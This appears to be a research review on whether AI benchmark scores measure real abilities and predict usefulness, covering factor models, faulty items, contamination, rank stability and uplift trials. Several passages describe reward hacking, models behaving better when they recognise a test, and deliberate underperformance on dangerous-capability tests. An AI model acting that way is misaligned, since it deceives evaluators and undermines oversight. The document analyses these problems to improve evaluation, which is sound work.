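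The fitting procedure chooses the first factor to explain as much of the shared variation in scores as possible. When models range from under one billion to over a hundred billion parameters, that factor is likely to reflect size, which makes it look like a general ability. An earlier study of 591 models found such a factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size.

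According to the thesis, the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues have a related weakness. Their weighted averages don't account for measurement error, so if a model loses points because it misreads one test's instructions, the loss counts as lower ability.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term and lets size influence the abilities, as in a scaling law:

f = w log n + u

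where n is the number of parameters, w is how much each ability grows with size, and u is whatever size doesn't explain. Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, so Kearns first converts each share of correct answers s, using the guessing rate c:

x = log((s − c) / (1 − s))

The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, and covered 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks are multiple-choice puzzles such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them.

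A plain factor model produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and size explained 47% of the differences between AI models' scores on that factor. In the structured factor model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third, which appeared mainly in the largest AI models, on puzzles with many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

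The results don't fully support that. Kearns also fitted a version with converted scores but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as in the version with size. So converting the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made very little difference. The new factors also still follow size closely. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the raw scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something besides size also links the subtask scores. Training text is an obvious candidate, since the number of parameters doesn't reflect how long or how well a developer trained the model.

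Including size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, though other measures of fit became slightly worse.

The thesis also tests prediction. Kearns held out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the held-out subtask to learn how those abilities relate to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on converted scores, with and without Temporal sequences, the subtask that every method predicted worst.

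| Method | All 19 subtasks | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Scores on other puzzles clearly helped prediction, since both ability-based methods did far better than predicting from size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and most of its lead came from one subtask.

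The held-out tests also came from the same benchmark and used the same format, so the thesis doesn't show that these abilities predict results on a different kind of test. A forecaster would need a new model's scores on 18 subtasks to predict its score on the nineteenth. The approach is a sensible way to look for separate abilities, but it hasn't yet shown that a benchmark measures any of them.

### Finding the items that misbehave

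Faulty items can make a benchmark fail these checks, but correlations between whole benchmarks don't show which items to fix. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for faulty items with a method named BSDProbe. They rank six models by overall performance on a benchmark and have each model answer every item 20 times. If an item measures the same thing as the rest, higher-ranked models should succeed on it at least as often as lower-ranked ones. BSDProbe flags an item when higher-ranked models succeed less often, by more than chance would readily explain.

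The researchers repeated this with three different sets of six models.

| Benchmark | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 48% to 58% |
| MMLU | 27% to 32% |
| TriviaQA | 25% to 37% |
| PopQA | 20% to 27% |
| GSM8K | 4% to 28% |
| MATH | 4% to 8% |

The researchers inspected flagged items and found duplicate options, wrong reference answers and a question that didn't make clear who it was about. They also found a mistake in their own program for extracting the reference answers to MATH.

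Some flagged questions may be sound, so the flags don't show that half of GPQA is broken. The threshold lets through up to about 5% false alarms, which could explain most of the flags on MATH. A sound question can also produce a falling curve. On a hard question with four options, a weak model that guesses is right 25% of the time, while a somewhat better model may choose a tempting wrong option every time. This could be common on GPQA, because its questions are very hard for the models in the study, most of which have at most 32 billion parameters. The large range for GSM8K shows how much the flags depend on which models answer the questions.

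BSDProbe also identifies items that don't help compare models. For one set of models, success on 62% of PopQA's items didn't rise overall from the weakest model to the strongest. Some of these items may be useful for other models, so an evaluator should repeat the analysis before deleting any.

### When developers train for the test

All these checks describe a benchmark at the time they are run. Once a score affects sales or reputations, developers have a reason to raise it, and the score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure.

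The crudest way an evaluation can fail to measure what it claims to measure is contamination, where the test questions end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident because public benchmarks spread across the internet. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions written in the style of GSM8K than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. Evaluators can run the same comparison on any benchmark. They can also add a unique string of characters, called a "canary", to the benchmark's files. This helps developers filter the files out of training data and helps evaluators detect models that have seen them.

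OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after its release in August 2024. In response to such cases, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would include checks for leaked items, a list of requirements that are needed to pass the tests but missing from the task description, and a second score on a cleaner subset of items.

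Contamination is particularly bad for forecasts because it usually gets worse over time. Models trained after a benchmark becomes popular are more likely than earlier models to have its questions in their training data, so scores rise faster than the models really improve.

Developers can also train a model for the kind of task in a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating, but they found that it distorts comparisons between models. When they gave all the models the same training on the task, the newer ones lost their 7-point lead on MMLU and followed the same scaling law as the older ones.

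Reward hacking is hard to spot because a successful hack is scored like any other success, and repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a model has a 1% chance per attempt of tricking the scoring program, it has a 63% chance of "solving" an impossible item within 100 attempts. Measuring rare successes with large samples therefore requires unusually reliable scoring. If a benchmark's scoring program is weak, its pass@k curve may partly measure how often models find the weakness.

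Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, matters most in tests of behaviour. Suppose two models each take some forbidden shortcut in 20% of real tasks, but in only 2% of tasks that they recognise as tests. The older model recognises one test in ten and the newer one nine in ten. The evaluator will measure rates of 18.2% for the older model and 3.8% for the newer one, and will report a great improvement even though both take the shortcut equally often in real tasks. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills and so appear less capable than it is.

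A model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning, so counting how often it mentions that it may be in one gives only a rough idea of the problem. Evaluators can learn more by making the same test more and less realistic and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The best comparison is with records of ordinary use, which outside evaluators rarely have.

### Rankings, scores and Moritz Hardt's proposal

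Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks but still defends their use. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet for everyone to use and made enormous progress by competing on it. Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) is about why this worked.

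His explanation, in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another while scores don't. Image classifiers rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built "ImageNot", a dataset of noisy images from the web that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the leading designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *SHELF* (2026) found a similar result for 24 models that convert text into numbers for use in search, whose rankings on two collections of library subjects had a correlation of 0.96.

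Language models follow this pattern less closely, and Hardt thinks unequal preparation is a major reason. ImageNet models all trained on the same pictures, but each language model has its own training text, which is often secret. He compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed. To make preparation more equal, he proposes fine-tuning each model on the same examples of the task before testing it.

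Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, which took 1,464 fine-tuning runs. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without fine-tuning and about 88% of the time with it (Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

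The ranking of models by loss on new text agreed poorly with their benchmark rankings before fine-tuning (τ = 0.48) and much better after it (0.74). For models fresh from pretraining, loss before fine-tuning was already a good guide to benchmark rankings afterwards (0.78). Loss, which is easy to forecast, may therefore be a better guide to what a model can learn to do than to what it does without fine-tuning.

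However, the method only partly meets the psychologists' standards. Benchmarks in the same field agreed more after the training, but so did benchmarks in different fields, often to nearly the same degree. A single factor then explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this factor, which rises with pretraining compute, as a model's potential. A mathematics benchmark used this way measures general potential well, but it is a poor measure of mathematical ability in particular.

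The method also requires training examples, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some companies don't give. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set. This brought the model rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark closer together and didn't change rankings that already agreed.

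Rankings of models with similar scores remain fragile. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Hardt himself warns that rankings that combine many tasks have the same problems as elections. For example, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

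A safety team also needs more than rankings. If a company has promised stricter precautions for any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it needs to know whether its new model can. A ranking below a competitor's model doesn't answer that, because both models might be able to help, or neither. Zhang and colleagues agree that judging whether a model is ready for release still requires testing it as it is.

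Rankings may not be the more reliable choice for safety evaluations. Hardt's evidence comes from capability tests, and Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often rank models differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places depending on the benchmark and how answers were marked. The safest and least safe models were easy to identify, but the order in the middle was unstable.

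Training a model before testing it is useful in safety work if evaluators keep the absolute score. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a test of dangerous skills should measure what the model can do after fine-tuning. The same step would invalidate a test of behaviour, because fine-tuning on examples of good conduct changes the behaviour being measured.

An absolute claim that a model can do something is also easier to support than a claim that it can't. If an agent breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network without help, that shows it has the ability, whatever its rank and however few items the test has. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of ability, a small token budget, a poor set-up or a model that was holding back. A safety team that wants to rule out a capability therefore has to show that its test would have detected it, for example by fine-tuning the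 model, raising the budget and checking that a model known to have the skill passes.

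## Comparing scores with what happens when people use the models

Evaluators can also compare benchmark scores with an outcome, such as how long people take to finish their work with a model's help. If people do better with higher-scoring models, the scores are useful in practice, even if researchers disagree about which ability they measure.

Comparing scores with what happens in use requires at least two models with different scores. Most studies of AI at work compare people who have AI with people who don't, which shows whether a model helps but not whether a higher-scoring model would help more. These studies can still test what people expect from AI based on benchmarks. In the best-known one, nearly everyone's expectation was wrong.

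### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

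The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. The developers forecast −24%, outside economics experts forecast −39%, and outside machine learning experts forecast −38%. The measured S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

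Benchmark scores seemed to support the optimistic forecasts, but they would have predicted much less help if adjusted for how well the developers knew their code. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. On a logistic curve with a β of 0.6, such a model would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks on its own, which would seem to save a developer considerable time. But METR's human times come from people who are new to the code. If a newcomer would need eight hours for a task that takes one of these developers two, the model's chance of completing it falls to 14%.

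Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for their result. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so some were still learning the tool. The researchers also warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

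In February 2026, METR (2026) called these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 60% on three of them and by 5% on the rest. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer withholds those three, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

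Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the trial measured, but it can't say how much more.

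The 19% slowdown therefore applies to people who knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools, and nobody has an equally good estimate for current models. A trial that compares two models avoids the main problem, which is that some participants have to work without AI.

### Giving people a better model

In November 2026, METR ran a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) that randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

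Benchmarks had put Fable 5 well ahead of Opus 4.6. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety had found that Fable 5 completed about four times as many freelance projects. Fable 5 was also better in the pilot, but people evidently don't work four times as fast with it. The index measures what a model can finish alone, while the people in the pilot could correct a model's mistakes.

A speed-up of 1.8 also doesn't mean the final result was 1.8 times as good. If each doubling of working time cut the script's running time by another 10%, a 1.8-fold speed-up would leave the Fable 5 group's script only about 9% faster after eight hours. The pilot used one task with a result a computer can measure, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

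Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied Fable 5 in ordinary use. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, a US export control directive cut off all access to the model for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua followed the pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 Fable 5 users on the code-sharing site GitHub before, during and after the suspension.

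Hua's comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Subtracting their changes from those of the Fable 5 users removes the effect of anything the two groups shared, such as a holiday. Hua also studied several ordinary upgrades by comparing each developer's work in the week before and the week after they switched models. Where both models had SWE-Bench Pro scores, the newer one scored 5 to 18 points higher.

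| Comparison | Outcome | Change with the higher-scoring model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 available or suspended | Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) |
| Five upgrades | Merged within seven days | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Six upgrades | Pull requests merged per week | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Five upgrades | Pull requests with a failed automated check | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

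None of these changes is statistically significant, but the merge rate had little room to rise because developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged. The merge rate is also a weak sign of quality, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

The weekly count has no such ceiling, so it is a better test, but its interval includes a modest benefit. Hua cites an experiment by Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for professional tasks by about 8%. At that rate, an upgrade after three months would save about 2%, which is too little for Hua's data to distinguish from no effect. The data do make it unlikely that a typical upgrade raises the number of merged pull requests by much more than 10%. They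 can't show whether developers saved time and spent it on something else.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. In a survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers that Hua cites, more than half said they could fully hand off no more than 20% of their work. If Hua is right, users rarely delegate the kind of task that only the newer model solves on SWE-Bench Pro. Easy test items similarly fail to separate strong models because all of those models can solve them. METR's pilot gave people a task that they could keep improving for eight hours, so a better model had room to make a difference.

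### More code and a little more software

Developers' output has risen a good deal since they began using AI, though AI did not cause all of the rise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

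He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. This gave their main estimate, a 1.46-fold increase in output for someone using AI as much as developers did in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into more pieces.

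Three new Claude models came out during the study, and two of them, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had a reputation for large gains on coding benchmarks. If those gains carried over to real work, developers who used AI should have pulled further ahead of those who didn't after each release. He and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but the test was weak because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the records don't show who used which model.

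The gains differed much more between newer and older repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. This fits the 2025 trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. It also suggests that a benchmark built from one kind of project may poorly predict results for another.

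With the extra code, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews became common. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but reversals reflect only the most obvious mistakes.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers across three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. However, according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but downloads and user reviews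 didn't rise to match.

The researchers attribute the difference to stages of the work that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can replace very little of the other. A standard economic formula shows how strong this effect is:

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here Y is output, A is AI's contribution and H is human effort, all set to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are for illustration. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26%. On these assumptions, a higher coding score has little further effect on the amount of software released until people reorganise the work or AI takes over more of the other stages.

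Measuring research has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Using standard economic assumptions, and assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on those assumptions.

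### Capable models with inexperienced users

Benchmark scores raised fears that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which Active Site tested whether such knowledge helps beginners. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with their safety filters turned off. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

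These percentages correspond to four people and five people. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a combined estimate put its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

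A written test can't measure manual skill, which is probably part of the explanation. Someone may get correct advice about keeping cells alive and still contaminate them. More capable models might give better advice or notice mistakes in a photograph, so the result may not apply to the models of late 2026.

A trial of medical advice more clearly separates what a model knows from how much it helps people. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use.

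| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than those using their normal sources. The models did very well alone on the same cases, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain why people often failed to name the right condition. People often left out important details, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but the user didn't choose it. The usual benchmarks of medical knowledge didn't predict these failures, and neither did tests in which another model played the patient.

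All three models were from 2024. A newer one might ask better questions and explain its answer more clearly, but a higher score on medical exams wouldn't show that it does, so an evaluator would have to test it with people. A doctor using the same model might do much better than a layperson, because a doctor knows which details matter.

### What buyers pay for

Benchmark scores can also be compared with sales, because customers have a reason to find out which models are worth the money. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* combines an ability scale estimated from benchmarks with weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. After its first few weeks, a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly because customers move to newer models from other companies.

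The rate of decline follows a simple rule:

rate of decline = sensitivity of demand to ability × growth in rivals' ability

On average, the rule matches the decline across twelve kinds of use, and the estimated sensitivity hardly changes when a different set of benchmarks measures ability. So benchmark scores predict something about how people use models, but the prediction is more useful for some kinds of work than for others. In programming, a leading model's share of use halves in about nine weeks. In role-play this takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline at all. Perhaps older models already translate well enough, or the benchmarks don't measure what translators need.

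However, revenue would follow benchmark scores even if the scores meant nothing, as long as buyers believed them, so revenue is a weaker criterion than a trial. Belief in the scores may help explain why programmers move so quickly to new models while Hua finds no clear rise in merged work. Programmers may also get benefits that pull requests don't show, such as saving time or having to supervise the model less. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since large companies with their own contracts buy elsewhere.

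List prices are even harder to interpret, because a higher price may reflect weak competition or high running costs as well as usefulness. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability scale based on benchmarks. New models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so a much better model may cost no more than its predecessor. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a constant level of ability fell by about 40% a year.

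Zhu also found that removing six benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the distances between them. Under two of the three statistical methods, this reduced the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of the price by 0.40 to 0.51, when the study's main estimate of that fall was only 0.51. A set of benchmarks can therefore put models in the right order and still give a very poor idea of how much better one is than another, which affects any attempt to say how much a higher score is worth.

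### How to run a validation study

A study that compares models can avoid most of these problems if the researchers settle its design before they see any results:

1. Choose models from several generations and several companies.
2. Use benchmark scores to forecast how well people will do with each model, and publish the forecasts before the study begins. Make a second set of forecasts from the models' release dates alone.
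3. Randomly assign the models, and hide their names where possible so that people's expectations don't affect the results.
4. Fix the tasks, the time limit, the outcomes and the statistical analysis.
5. Have each model do the same tasks alone, as in the medical trial.
6. Compare the results with both sets of forecasts, then repeat the study with newer models.

The forecasts from release dates are a baseline. If they are as accurate as the forecasts from benchmark scores, the benchmark adds no information beyond the fact that newer models are better. Testing the models alone helps to find the cause of a disappointing result. A model that fails alone lacks the ability, but if it succeeds alone and people do badly with it, the problem lies in how they use it. To find bottlenecks elsewhere, researchers have to follow the work further, for instance from the code to the finished release.

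Merali's experiment comes closest to this design. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models, and Merali registered the plan in advance. The experiment shows that such a study is feasible, but it measured progress by release date and training compute instead of testing forecasts from benchmark scores.

The choice of tasks also affects the result, because people change what they do once they have AI. METR (2026) expects the speed-up to be smallest on the tasks people did before AI and largest on the tasks they do now, with the gain in the value of their work in between. Suppose someone used to spend six hours a day on work that AI doesn't speed up and two hours on work that it makes four times as fast. With AI, the old day's work takes 6.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.23. If the person then spends four hours on each kind of work, the new day's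 work would have taken 20 hours without AI, a speed-up of 2.5. Researchers who don't choose between these measures in advance could report whichever looks better.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people on a fixed set of tasks with each new model. It estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost about $10,000 per model, or several times more if two or three engineers do each task. That is far cheaper than having experts mark one model's work on GDPval.

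Fifty tasks are enough to detect only large differences. If people's times on such tasks typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, a study needs about 22 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-fold speed-up like the one in METR's pilot. It needs about 700 tasks per model to detect a 10% reduction in time. Giving every model the same tasks reduces these numbers, because researchers can then account for each task's difficulty.

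More participants can't make up for a shortage of models. A study with 10,000 people and six models can measure precisely how useful each model is, but it has only six points for comparing usefulness with benchmark scores. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. If the models' usefulness rose with each generation, almost any benchmark whose scores also rose would reach that threshold, and so would the models' release dates.

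For the same reason, it is hard to find out which benchmark predicts usefulness best. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.95 across models, estimating the separate contribution of each takes about ten times as many models as it would if they were uncorrelated. A study that would otherwise need 20 models would need about 200, far more than any company would pay to test with people.

Researchers can learn more from a few models by testing how much they help people with several kinds of work. If a coding benchmark measures something specific to coding, models that score unusually high on it for their general level should help people more with programming than with other work, such as writing reports. Comparing each model's results across kinds of work removes the general improvement that all the scores share.

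They can also look for models on which the benchmarks disagree. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index but not in the tests that Hong ran on Epoch AI's own work. A trial that randomly assigned people to one model or the other could show which result better predicts how much a model helps. The models came out so close together that their release dates couldn't explain any difference in how much they helped.
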